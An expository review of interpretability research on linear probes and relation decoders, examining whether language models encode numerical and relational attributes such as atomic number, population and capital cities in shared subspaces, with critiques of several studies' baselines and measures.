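This band is too narrow for trained probes. The weights of a linear support vector regression are a weighted sum of the training states, so they lie in the span of those states. If the eleven states for each element nearly coincide, most of the variation is between the 50 elements, which span at most 49 directions around their average. Cosines between random vectors in 49 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√49 ≈ 0.14, and 99.9% of them fall within about ±0.47. The cosine between two probes trained on unrelated random labels could therefore easily exceed 0.036 if both kinds of prompt arrange the elements along the same directions.

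Correlated labels raise the cosine further. Atomic number and atomic mass are so strongly correlated that their probes would have similar weights even if the model represented only the element's position in the periodic table. A better baseline would keep the hidden states and shuffle the labels among the elements, using the same shuffle for both attributes to preserve their correlation.

Even with a good baseline, these cosines would not show whether a model encodes an element's group the same way in prompts about group and in prompts about atomic number, because Lei and Cooper compared probes for different attributes, each trained on prompts about its own attribute. They did not compare two group probes trained on different prompts.

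### What the late drop means

The preprint suggests that the score for unrequested attributes drops because later layers do not activate knowledge that isn't needed to predict the next token. The hidden state may no longer contain the information, or may contain it in a form that a linear regression can't recover.

The preprint's two attributes are an element's atomic number and its group. The atomic number determines the group, so as long as the model answers 12 to "The atomic number of Mg is", its final state contains enough information to work out the group using a periodic table. A linear probe may still fail to recover the group, because the relationship between the two numbers is not linear.

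In the reverse direction, however, where the prompt asks for the group and the probe predicts the atomic number, a drop in the score could reflect a real loss of information. The answer to "The group of Mg is" is 2, which is also the group of beryllium, calcium and strontium, so a late state could give the right answer without retaining anything more about the atomic number.

Other experiments in the study support the idea that late layers reshape information around the next token. Lei and Cooper compared statements with questions such as "What is the atomic number of Al?", which the model typically starts answering with "The". The probes did worse on the questions, and the gap grew with depth. From 60% depth onwards, the growth was significant in 12 of 15 tests, with a median τ of 0.55, and it was slower in the larger models. An attribute can therefore become harder to read in late layers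 because the answer is not the next word, even when the prompt asks for the attribute being probed.

Their results for Llama 2 7B also fit this account. Its accuracy at classifying groups stayed below 0.4, compared with more than 0.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, although regression worked about equally well in both models. Lei and Cooper point to how the models tokenize numbers. Llama 3 has a single token for every number below 1,000, while Llama 2 splits 12 into "1" and "2". Of the first 50 elements, 32 have a group number that starts with 1, so a state that specifies only the first digit leaves most of the groups indistinguishable.

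Near the end of the network, however, a probe for the requested attribute may be reading the answer that the model is about to give. In the preprint, a linear fit to approximate reconstructions of the final-layer vectors for the number tokens from 1 to 50 predicted the numbers with an R² of 0.98. A probe for an unrequested attribute has no such answer to read, so it can be expected to perform somewhat worse.

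The contrast between regression and classification also shows that the form of the information can change between layers. Suppose a layer stores period as a single number from 1 to 5. A regression can recover it perfectly, but a classifier cannot separate period 3 from the others with one cut-off, because periods 2 and 4 lie on opposite sides of period 3. If a later layer gives each period its own direction, the classifier also succeeds.

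Lei and Cooper interpret their results this way. They found that regression scores were already high in the middle layers, where most of the classifiers' mistakes were near misses. Classification of group and period was much better in the last layers, but for broad categories such as metal and non-metal, the middle layers did at least as well. The small number of elements per group and the penalty on the weights may account for part of the difference, but an ordered scale would produce such near misses.

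A circular arrangement of the groups would lower R² without losing any information about them. If the 18 groups are spaced evenly around a circle, group g has the coordinates cos(2πg/18) and sin(2πg/18), which identify it exactly. But groups 1 and 18 are neighbours on the circle and far apart as numbers, so if all groups are equally common, the best linear prediction of g from these coordinates has an R² of only 0.62. This case is plausible because the t-SNE plots show groups in a cyclic pattern in the middle layers, and Lei and Cooper's separate intervention experiments used a spiral built from the same angle.

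*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) offers a method suited to this problem. An ordinary regression probe tests whether one chosen quantity, such as the group number, is a linear function of the hidden state. Modell's probe instead learns which functions of a concept can be predicted linearly, then finds the directions that encode them. For groups on a circle, it should find the sine and cosine. Modell applied the probe to representations of time and space in Llama 2 7B. For time, Modell could influence the years in the model's completions by moving the hidden state along the curve the probe had found.

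A similar search on late states from prompts about atomic number could show whether some other function of the group is still linearly readable in those states. An ordinary classifier would be a simpler first step, but Lei and Cooper report classification scores only for matching prompts.

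## Fixed probes applied to another attribute

To test whether a model encodes two attributes in the same way, a researcher has to keep the probe fixed and change the question. A retrained probe can't establish this, though it can show that an attribute is decodable from prompts about something else. Takagi and colleagues ran test C on eight numerical attributes. They applied each attribute's probe unchanged to questions about the others and scored it on the attribute each question asked for.

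Takagi and colleagues took their evaluation data from Wikidata, a free database of facts. The data cover 402 people, each with a birth year, a death year and a year of starting work, and 777 places, each with an area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude. They asked the models questions such as "What is the area of Texas?" and read the hidden state at the last token. For comparison, they also probed the bare name, "Texas". They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B and 32B.

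### Partial least squares

Each probe's training data consisted of 1,000 other entities, from a dataset that Heinzerling and Inui (2024) built for *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. To avoid overfitting, Lei and Cooper penalised large weights, whereas Takagi and colleagues used partial least squares, which limits the probe to a few directions:

1. Subtract the averages from the hidden states and the labels.
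2. Give each entry of the hidden state a weight proportional to its covariance with the label. Of all directions, this one has the largest covariance with the label.
3. Compute each entity's score along this direction, and fit the labels to the scores by least squares.
4. Subtract what the scores explain from both the states and the labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remainder until there are k directions, called components.

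The result is still a linear formula, w · h + b. Heinzerling and Inui predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91 using seven components. Across attributes and models, two to six dimensions were generally enough to reach 95% of the best R². Takagi and colleagues averaged the results of the five combinations of layer and k that best predicted the source attribute.

Because step 2 relies on covariance, a component can absorb an attribute that merely correlates with the label. Suppose a hidden state holds two standardised numbers, s and t, with a correlation of 0.8, and the probe's target is s. The covariances with s are 1 and 0.8, so the first component is

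s + 0.8t

The component has a correlation of 0.96 with s and 0.94 with t. A one-component probe would therefore look like a good probe for s but predict t almost as well, even though s can be recovered separately from t. A second component would fix this, because two components are enough to recover any linear function of two numbers. Nobody knows how many components it takes to separate two attributes in a real hidden state, which has thousands of entries.

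*Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) develops significance tests for this method and draws a similar distinction. A significant result is evidence that the components predict the label better than chance, but it doesn't establish that any one direction represents the concept the label names.

### Correlations within and across attributes

Takagi and colleagues scored each probe by the rank correlation between its output and the true values. The table gives the average absolute value of these correlations. "Within" means the probe was scored on its own attribute, and "across" means it was scored on a different one.

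| Model | Within, question | Across, question | Within, bare name | Across, bare name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.818 | 0.251 | 0.736 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.807 | 0.291 | 0.736 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.731 | 0.196 | 0.674 | 0.178 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.766 | 0.207 | 0.728 | 0.190 |

Results differ widely between pairs of attributes, with standard deviations of about 0.2 around the averages. Correlations were high between the three attributes of people and mostly moderate between those of places. The true values follow the same pattern. In a larger Wikidata sample, birth year correlates at 0.98 with start of work and 0.96 with death year. Among the attributes of places, only area and population are closely related, with a correlation of 0.57. The other nine correlations lie between −0.29 and 0.23.

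Takagi and colleagues conclude that language models exaggerate real-world relationships between attributes, because some of the probes' correlations were higher than those between the true values. But in test C the question is about the target attribute. If the model puts every requested number in the same place, a probe for elevation will track population whenever the question is about population, even if the two are only weakly related in the world. A researcher could test for exaggeration by applying two probes to the same hidden states and checking whether their outputs correlate more strongly than the true values do.

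Bare names help separate these explanations. A prompt containing only "Texas" doesn't ask for any attribute, so there is no requested number for a shared slot to hold. Yet with bare names, the average correlation across attributes was 0.206 for Llama 3.1 8B, and asking a question raised it by only 0.045. The increase was about 0.02 in the Qwen models and 0.095 in Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the average therefore seems to come from correlated attributes or from probes that mix attributes. Individual pairs of attributes could still behave differently, and the probes for bare names and questions were fitted separately.

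The start-of-work probe predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe did. Takagi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model doesn't clearly separate the two attributes. However, the attributes have a correlation of 0.98, so the two probes were trained to predict nearly the same thing. The probes were also trained on different entities, and one set may have resembled the 402 test people more closely.

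### Fidelity and contamination

Takagi and colleagues used partial correlations to separate attributes that are correlated in the world. In the earlier example, a probe's output ŷ had a correlation of 0.9 with s and 0.72 with t. Its partial correlation with t, r(ŷ, t | s), was 0, while its partial correlation with s, r(ŷ, s | t), was 0.78. The probe's output therefore tracks s, and correlates with t only because s does.

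Takagi and colleagues define two measures for a probe trained on s:

- Fidelity is r(ŷ, s | t) when the questions ask for s.
- Contamination is r(ŷ, t | s) when the questions ask for t.

Contamination rises if t leaks into the probe's reading of s, as the name suggests. It also rises if the model has a common slot for requested values, because it is measured on questions about t. In the earlier example of a model that always puts the requested attribute first, the probe for s would have a fidelity and a contamination of 1. To measure leakage alone, a researcher would calculate r(ŷ, t | s) from questions about s.

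The plots for Llama 3.1 8B show both measures by layer for two pairs of attributes. The table arranges the results by question. Each value is a partial correlation with the requested attribute, controlling for the other attribute in the pair.

| Question asks for | Probe for that attribute (fidelity) | Probe for the other attribute (contamination) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Above 0.3 | Above 0.4 |
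| Start of work | Below 0.2 | Below 0.2 |
| Population | Above 0.7 | Above 0.4 |
| Area | Below 0.6 | Below 0.3 |

Takagi and colleagues report that the birth-year probe has higher fidelity than contamination, while the start-of-work probe it is paired with has higher contamination than fidelity. In the other pair, the population probe is also faithful, while the area probe shows more contamination. The other models gave similar patterns, with less contamination in Qwen2.5-32B. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models encode birth year and population more strongly because these facts are more prominent in the training data, and that knowledge of the rarer attributes is mixed up with knowledge of the common ones.

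The results for people have a simpler explanation. Both probes do better on questions about birth year than on questions about start of work. Two identical probes would produce this pattern if the hidden states specified birth years more precisely. The model may have learned birth years better, or Wikidata's dates for starting work may be less consistent because the start of a career is often unclear. Neither possibility requires birth-year information to interfere with the start-of-work probe in particular.

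The places are different. For each attribute, the probe trained on it appears to do better than the other probe, so the two probes distinguish area from population to some extent.

Partial correlations are also sensitive to small changes when two attributes are almost perfectly correlated. Suppose a probe's output has a correlation of 0.90 with birth year and 0.89 with start of work. Since the two attributes have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, the partial correlations are 0.31 with birth year and 0.09 with start of work. Swapping the 0.90 and 0.89 would also swap the 0.31 and 0.09. A difference of 0.01, which could come from the choice of training entities, is therefore enough to reverse which attribute appears to dominate. The result for area and population is more reliable because their correlation is only 0.57.

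### A shared scale for magnitude

Takagi and colleagues hypothesized that a model represents the size of a number in the same subspace whatever the number measures. If so, a probe for one attribute should rank entities correctly on another, even when the two attributes are unrelated.

The best test would pair an attribute of people with an attribute of places. No entity has both a birth year and a population, so correlated facts about an entity couldn't explain why a birth-year probe ranks cities by population. Takagi and colleagues report that correlations across people and places varied between models and were occasionally moderate in the Llama models. This is weak support for a universal scale, and other properties, such as how famous the entity is, could produce some of the correlation. Takagi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find a single subspace that represents every numerical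 attribute.

They also tested whether irrelevant numbers in the prompt affect the probe's output. Before asking for the area of Sapporo, for example, they gave the areas of eight other places. The probe's output moved towards the average of those eight areas, even after they controlled for the true value. This effect was strongest in the middle layers of the Llama models. It suggests that numbers in the prompt and numbers from memory affect the same directions. But the examples in the prompt were always about the same attribute as the question, so the experiment doesn't show that areas and populations share a scale.

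Research on numbers written in the prompt suggests that models reuse the same arrangement of numbers across tasks, but not the same directions. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave four language models sentences containing the numbers 1 to 9, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three". They then shifted, rotated and rescaled the arrangement of the nine numbers in one task to match it as closely as possible to the arrangement in another. The average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 or more when they shuffled the numbers. But in Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another.

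*Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports a similar result for arithmetic in multimodal models. Rotating and rescaling the hidden states recovered the right number 91.4% of the time when the operation stayed the same but the type of input changed. The shared structure also appeared outside the part of the hidden state that determines the next digit, so it did not come only from the model preparing to write the same digits.

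In such a model, a fixed probe could score low on test C while a linear map between the states scores high, because the probe's direction doesn't rotate with the states. A probe trained on several kinds of number may still find a direction that works for all of them. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a probe trained on ordinary decimals and scientific notation predicted the logarithm of a number's size with an R² above 0.998. The same study suggests that numbers in scientific papers may be harder for a single probe because numbers with different roles occupy different subspaces.

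In these studies the model has just read the numbers, whereas Takagi and colleagues' questions require it to recall one. Still, the evidence as a whole favours an encoding that is partly shared across attributes. Correlated facts account for much of the high transfer between the attributes of people. The higher scores after a question are compatible with some common encoding of requested values, especially in Llama 3.1 70B, but they don't show that the model uses one scale for every attribute.

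### The invariant subspace theorem

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue mathematically that transformers, the type of network behind these language models, must represent certain features in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. This gives a reason to expect fixed probes to work, though not necessarily a guarantee. They start from the fact that parts of a transformer read the hidden state linearly. For instance, the unembedding matrix multiplies the final hidden state to give a score for each possible next token.

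They call a feature f "communicable" if several contexts share the same value of f and if there is a list of numbers φ such that

φ · W h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

Here h(c) is the hidden state in context c, W is the matrix of the linear component, and g assigns a number to each value of the feature. The theorem states that the part of h(c) relevant to a communicable feature always lies in the same subspace.

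Combining φ and W gives a single weight vector, w = Wᵀφ, and the condition becomes w · h(c) = g(f(c)). If two contexts have the same value of f, then w · h(c) is the same for both, so their hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information about f that this component reads therefore lies along w, which doesn't depend on the context.

The theorem does not predict that test B will succeed, because its condition already requires one fixed set of weights to work in every context. Suppose f is an element's group. If the contexts include prompts about both group and atomic number, the theorem assumes that a fixed group probe works on both, which is what test B is meant to find out. If the contexts include only prompts about group, the theorem doesn't apply to prompts about atomic number.

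The theorem is more relevant to test C. In the imaginary model that puts the requested attribute first, no fixed weights recover t from both kinds of prompt, so t is not communicable across them. But "the value that the prompt asks for" is communicable, with weights (1, 0). Real models have a similar constraint near the output, where the same unembedding matrix has to produce the token "12" whether the question is about an atomic number or a child's age. This gives some reason to expect requested values to share an encoding in the last layers, but not attributes that the prompt doesn't ask for, or values in earlier layers, where different components can read different directions.

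Saurez and colleagues tested the related prediction that the hidden state for a word such as "France" gives the direction for recognising descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Without any training, this method classified descriptions of five countries with 83% accuracy in Llama 3 8B. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The experiment tests whether a direction works across descriptions of the same country, but it doesn't compare questions about different attributes.

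Other experiments show that the weights needed to read a feature can depend on context, so a fixed probe can fail when the context changes. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience. They trained a probe that had several sets of weights and learned which set to use for each character at each position. One set read the trait of the character being described, and another read the trait of the previous character. The two sets had a correlation of only 0.11, although they read the same 15 traits. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that statements could move from the factual side of a linear direction to the non-factual side during a conversation, and vice versa. Neither study examined stored facts about an entity.

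### Evidence from test B

No published study appears to have run test B on facts a model learned in its original training. Such a study could, for example, check whether an area probe still reads area when the question is about population.

The closest example is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on invented biographies, in which a job probe failed on statements about birthdays. They ran it as a check on their method rather than a main result, using models of up to 4 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on the biographies. The probe predicted only the first token of the job, from a late layer.

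Another of their experiments helps show whether the birthday states lacked the job or merely encoded it differently. They trained new linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the final hidden state, using 9,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing. Some inputs stopped before the sentence mentioned the relevant attribute. For example, a classifier predicting a person's job might receive a biography that ended just before the name of the person's university. Classifiers given such inputs, or only the person's name, did much worse than those whose input included the words introducing the job.

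These probes were retrained, so a change of direction can't explain their poor performance. At the final layer of these models, a linear probe seems largely unable to read an attribute that the text doesn't yet require. The failure in test B is therefore more likely due to the attribute being absent than to a change of direction, although the two experiments used different layers and prompts. This conclusion may also not extend to ordinary facts, because Zhang and colleagues drew each person's attributes at random, whereas an element's group and atomic number are related and the model has seen both in many contexts.

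Takagi and colleagues could run test B with the predictions they already have. They would compare the area probe's output on population questions with the true areas, controlling for population. The bare names would be a useful baseline because they mention neither attribute.

A more demanding version could follow *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), which trains linear classifiers on some conditions and tests them on conditions left out of training. For facts, researchers could train an area probe on questions about area, elevation and latitude together, then test it on questions about population for places that were not in the training data. Its failure would be better evidence against a common encoding than the failure of a probe trained only on questions about area.

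## Relation decoders applied to other relations

Researchers have also applied readouts for one relation to another relation when the answers are words, such as a musician's instrument or a landmark's country. Most of this work uses relation decoders. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) derived these decoders from the language model itself instead of training them on labels.

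A relation decoder takes an entity's hidden state from one layer and estimates the final hidden state, from which the model predicts its answer. If one affine map does this well for most entities, the layers in between act almost like a single matrix multiplication and addition for that relation.

### Building a decoder from the model

The main experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights whose hidden states have 4,096 entries. The decoder for "plays the instrument" takes five steps:

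1. Choose eight musicians. For each, write a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", and put the other seven in front of it with their instruments as examples.
2. Run the model and record two hidden states: s, at the last token of the musician's name in a chosen layer, and o, at the end of the prompt in the last layer. Call the computation between them F, so that o = F(s).
3. Calculate the Jacobian J of F at s. This is a matrix of slopes, in which each entry gives how fast one number in o changes with one number in s.
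4. Average the eight Jacobians to get W, and average the eight values of F(s) − Js to get b.
5. For a new musician, calculate the formula below and convert the result into a token with the model's own output layer.

o ≈ βWs + b

With β = 1, this is the average of eight tangent-line approximations to F. For four relations, Hernandez and colleagues found that the real change in o between two entities was on average 2.5 to 4.3 times the change W predicts, so they multiply W by β to compensate.

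An example with invented scores shows the effect of multiplying Ws by β. Suppose b, which is the same for every country, gives Paris a score of 5 and Rome a score of 4. For Italy, Ws adds 0.6 to Rome and subtracts 0.1 from Paris. With β = 1, Paris scores higher, 4.9 to 4.6. With β = 2.25, the value chosen for GPT-J, Rome scores higher, 5.35 to about 4.78. In GPT-J itself, raising β from 1 to 2.25 increased average faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.59.

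Faithfulness here is the share of entities for which the decoder's top token matches the model's own. Hernandez and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, and only entities that GPT-J gets right, so the decoder's top token is correct exactly when it matches the model's. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a linear readout to reproduce the model's probabilities for all candidate answers.

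Across 47 relations, almost half the decoders were more than 60% faithful. The decoder for a company's CEO was less than 6% faithful, although GPT-J can name the CEOs of dozens of companies. This kind of readout therefore misses some facts that the model can recall.

These scores should be compared with a baseline of 0.17, the average faithfulness of the decoder when β = 0, where it ignores the entity and gives the same answer every time. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) similarly warns that faithfulness can be inflated when the model and the decoder both keep returning one default token.

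### How a decoder differs from a trained probe

A relation decoder is less likely than a trained probe to learn a task that the model never performs, because W and b come from the model's derivatives and the researcher tunes only β and the layer. When Hernandez's team trained a linear regression on the same eight examples, it was less faithful than the decoder for every type of relation.

However, testing on new entities is less informative for a decoder than for a trained probe. A probe trained on France and Spain cannot have learned Italy's capital from its training data. But W summarises the later layers of a model trained on many texts about Italy, so the association between Italy and Rome could in principle be in W and not in the hidden state. Decoders that started from the entity's token embedding, before any layer had processed it, did much worse, which counts against this possibility.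 The early layers evidently add something that the decoder needs.

The examples in the prompt also reveal the relation before the model reaches the entity's name, which might be why the hidden state contains the answer. To check, Hernandez and colleagues applied the same decoders to prompts consisting of the name alone, and faithfulness was similar. They also applied decoders for sport and university to the hidden states from "Bill Bradley was a". Both produced high-scoring answers for Bradley, a former basketball player and Princeton graduate. This is some of the clearest evidence that an entity's hidden state contains several of its attributes even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

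The decoders also help explain why Lei and Cooper's probes for unrequested attributes got worse in late layers. For "plays the sport of", faithfulness held up from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, then fell sharply. In prompts without those words, where the sport came right after the athlete's name, faithfulness kept rising in the later layers. The hidden state at the name seems to lose information about the sport when the next word is "plays" but keep it when the next word is the sport.

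### Every decoder on every relation

A decoder that captures one specific relation should fail on others. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) tests this by applying each decoder to the entities of every other relation. This resembles test C, except that the decoder reads the hidden state at the entity's name instead of at the end of the question. The results form a square table, with each decoder's score on its own relation along the diagonal. Faithfulness in this study means agreement with the true value, regardless of the model's own answer.

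For the original 47 relations, most decoders did best on their own relation, but several scores off the diagonal exceeded 0.7. The team then assembled 79 relations with deliberate overlaps, and blocks of interchangeable decoders appeared:

- The decoders for the stereotypical gender of an occupation, a personal characteristic and a university degree all scored about 0.65 on each other's entities. On characteristics, the occupation decoder even beat the characteristic decoder.
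- Decoders that return a country worked across landmarks, cities, languages and first names.
- Decoders for the opposites of adjectives and of nouns worked on each other's words.
- The decoders for a chip's manufacturer and for the mathematician a theorem is named after also worked on each other's entities. In both cases the answer is usually part of the name, so the decoder only has to copy it.

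Spelling produced overlaps too. The decoder for a word's first letter did well on superlatives, probably because "tallest" starts with the same token as "tall" and the evaluation checks only the first token.

Christ and colleagues conclude that decoders extract coarse properties, such as "a country", rather than specific relations, such as "the country where this landmark stands". The blocks appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B as well as GPT-J.

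The gender result is weaker evidence than the country blocks, which have many possible answers. Gender has only two, so always giving the more common one is right at least half the time, and 0.65 is not far above that baseline. Two decoders that nearly always answered "man" would also be interchangeable.

It is also unclear how the team obtained the decoders in the table. The team describes training them on true answers, but a matrix with 16.8 million entries should fit a few dozen training pairs almost perfectly. The two decoders for fruit colours scored only about 0.3 on their own relations, which suggests that the decoders came from Jacobians or that the test pairs were not used in training.

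Some of the properties are narrower than "gender" or "age". Decoders for the gender of named people, such as actors and athletes, formed a separate block from decoders for the gender associated with occupations and degrees. If a single gender direction served every kind of entity, these two blocks would have merged. Relations that the team had grouped under age, such as the young of an animal and a president's birth year, had nothing in common.

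The overlap makes the decoders easy to compress. The 47 original matrices contain about 788 million numbers. The team trained a tensor network, which assembles all the matrices from a small set of shared parts. It used fewer than a million numbers and was more faithful than the separate Jacobian decoders, which averaged 0.41. The gains were modest on entities left out of training, where the network averaged 0.42 across the 79 relations, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer.

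The network can also produce a decoder for a relation it has never seen, given an embedding of that relation. Except in arithmetic, this worked only when the training set contained a relation so similar that its decoder would also have worked. After training on relations such as "number plus 6", the network produced decoders for unseen additions and subtractions that averaged 0.96. These relations form a regular series, so a new one usually has close neighbours on both sides. Relations such as a company's CEO and a star's constellation do not form a series like this.

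Most entities in the country block have only one prominent country, so a decoder for "the country most associated with this" would answer all the questions about them correctly. Cross-evaluation on these entities therefore also can't show whether decoders are able to make finer distinctions. Testing this requires entities with two different values of the same kind, such as a country whose capital is not its largest city.

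### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, which studies why some relations decode well and others hardly at all. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the decoder for capitals matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time, while the decoder for a person's father matched it 7.5% of the time. The researchers suspected that the difference comes mostly from what the entity's hidden state already contains.

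To measure this they built an entity lens. It uses Jacobians, like a relation decoder, but takes them from a neutral prompt, "{} is known for", filled in with other entities of the same type. The simplest version is

lens(e) = mean(Jᵢ) · s

where s is the hidden state of entity e and the Jᵢ are the Jacobians for the other entities. A contrastive version first subtracts each of those entities' states from s. Neither version uses the relation, its prompts or its answers. For each relation, the team looked up how highly the lens ranks the model's answer among all tokens and took the median over entities.

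The median rank was about 3 for a city's country, where the relation decoder was 89% faithful, and about 32,000 for a company's CEO, where it was 5% faithful. Across 28 relations, the contrastive lens score and faithfulness had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation was about 0.76 after controlling for either how common the answer tokens are or how many entities share each answer.

The largest exceptions were relations whose answers were either very varied or concentrated on a few. Decoders for a person's father or mother, which have hundreds of possible answers, were less faithful than their lens scores predicted. Decoders could be more faithful than predicted when a few answers covered most entities, as with the continent of a landmark. The decoder for a person's university was 59% faithful despite a very poor lens score, because the model's answer was just "University" for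 54 of the 91 people. First tokens also caused an error in two relations about presidents and years, because the tokenizer puts a separate space before a year. The model and the decoder both predicted that space, so faithfulness came out as a perfect 1. Leaving that error in would have lowered the correlation across the 28 relations from 0.74 to 0.42.

In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, applying the model's output layer directly to the entity's hidden state predicted faithfulness better than the lens did. The lens is much worse at predicting which individual facts will decode. Within a relation, the median correlation between the lens's ranking of an answer and the decoder's was 0.24. Some of the mismatch comes from mistaken identity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top tokens included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi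 Henry Sobel.

Training data may explain why some hidden states evoke an answer and others don't. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often each fact's entity and value appeared together in the model's training text. They judged decoders by causality, the share of cases in which an edit calculated from the decoder makes the model give a different entity's value. They preferred causality to faithfulness because a model that keeps predicting the same token can make a decoder look faithful.

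In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, average co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. Causality averaged above 0.9 for relations whose pairs appeared together more than about 1,000 times in that model's training data. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a smaller OLMo model. In the OLMo models, how early in training a relation reached the threshold made no difference.

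Accuracy usually rises with frequency, but not always. OLMo gave the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The linear decoder's causality was just 44%, so a model can evidently answer well without a good linear decoder. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim about frequency, since that would require retraining models on altered data. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B, but the two studies used different measures of decoder quality and different types of correlation.

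### Swapping the entity term

The decoder's formula consists of an entity term, βWs, which varies by entity, and an anchor, b, which is the same for every entity. Cross-evaluation always transfers W and b together, so it can't show which of them is specific to the relation.

To separate them, Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and for which the model names both cities correctly. They combined the anchor from one relation with the entity term from the other. They did the same with 24 athletes and the relations "position" and "sport". The table gives the number of correct answers.

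| Anchor | Entities | Own entity term | Other relation's entity term | Entity lens as entity term | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The capital anchor gives 12 correct capitals with its own entity term. It also gives 12 with the entity term for largest cities, 11 of them for the same countries. So the anchor largely determines whether the decoder gives capitals or largest cities, while the entity term supplies information about the country that is useful for both. The anchor alone gives no correct capitals, so it doesn't simply store the answers.

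An invented example shows how adding a constant can turn "largest city" into "capital". Suppose Australia's entity term favours both of its well-known cities, and each anchor adds one point to every city of the right kind:

| Token | Australia's entity term | With capital anchor | With largest-city anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Canberra | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Ottawa | 0 | 1 | 0 |
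| Toronto | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The capital anchor raises Ottawa as much as Canberra, but only Canberra was already close to the top. This would reconcile the experiment with the cross-evaluation results. Related decoders can have nearly interchangeable matrices but retrieve different attributes because their anchors differ.

W does depend somewhat on the relation, however. The largest-city decoder lost 4 of its 12 correct answers when the entity terms were swapped. With an entity term from a prompt about currencies, the decoders kept only 6 of the 12 correct capitals and 5 of the 12 correct largest cities. The entity lens did about as well as the currency term. The choice of example entities mattered less. Across 500 anchors built from other countries, the capital decoder averaged 10.7 correct answers with its own entity term and 9.7 with the swapped one.

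The sample is small, and the decoder fails on 10 of the 22 countries even before any swap. Many of these countries appear less often in text. The decoder got 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset right for each relation, but only 5 of the 13 that the team added. It wrongly answered Paris for both Ivory Coast and Morocco. The team also chose β = 3 after looking at an earlier version of the experiment that used some of the same entities.

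### Several attributes in one vector

In the Australia example, one vector contains several attributes and the rest of the network selects among them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can store facts this way. The proof assumes N entities and R relations, with all answers drawn from the same pool of N values.

In their construction, each value has a code made of +1s and −1s, and an entity's vector consists of the codes for its R answers, one after another. The token for relation j adds the number j to the end of the vector. The MLP then applies this formula to every number v in block ℓ:

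output = max(0, v − 2|ℓ − j|) − max(0, −v − 2|ℓ − j|)

In the requested block, ℓ = j, so the formula returns v unchanged. In every other block, 2|ℓ − j| is at least 2. Since v is 1 or −1, both maxima are 0, and every entry in the block becomes 0. Suppose an entity's job is coded as (1, −1) and its birthplace as (−1, −1). If the question is about relation 2, the birthplace, block 1 becomes (0, 0) and block 2 remains (−1, −1).

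Each code needs about 6 log₂ N numbers, so doubling the number of entities, N, adds only six numbers per relation to each vector. The facts are stored in the entity vectors rather than in the MLP, which is a general-purpose selector.

Training produced similar solutions. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 entities, with up to 16 relations. In models large enough to learn the facts, a separate linear readout for each relation recovered almost all the values for entities not used to fit it. Because the facts were random, correlated attributes can't explain this result. The team then invented new facts and calculated entity vectors to encode them, without changing the MLP. The model answered many questions about the new facts without further training.

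In most of the models whose vectors were too small to hold all the facts, 78–84% of the errors were the right entity's value for a different relation, compared with 0.4% expected by chance.

Selecting a block is more powerful than adding an anchor. An anchor can favour capitals over other cities because capitals have something in common, but it can't favour birth years over death years, since the same year can be one person's birth year and another's death year. For such pairs the difference between the two decoders has to be in W, so swapping their entity terms should make each decoder return the other attribute. Rohweder and colleagues did not test a pair like this.

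The evidence from real language models covers only the entity vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, using 42 relations of people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Each probe took the hidden state at the entity's name as input and predicted the output layer's vector for the first token of the answer. They trained the probes on 80% of the entities and tested them on the other 20%, so training gave the probes no information about the test entities. This avoids a concern about Jacobian decoders, which may themselves contain the facts they appear to extract.

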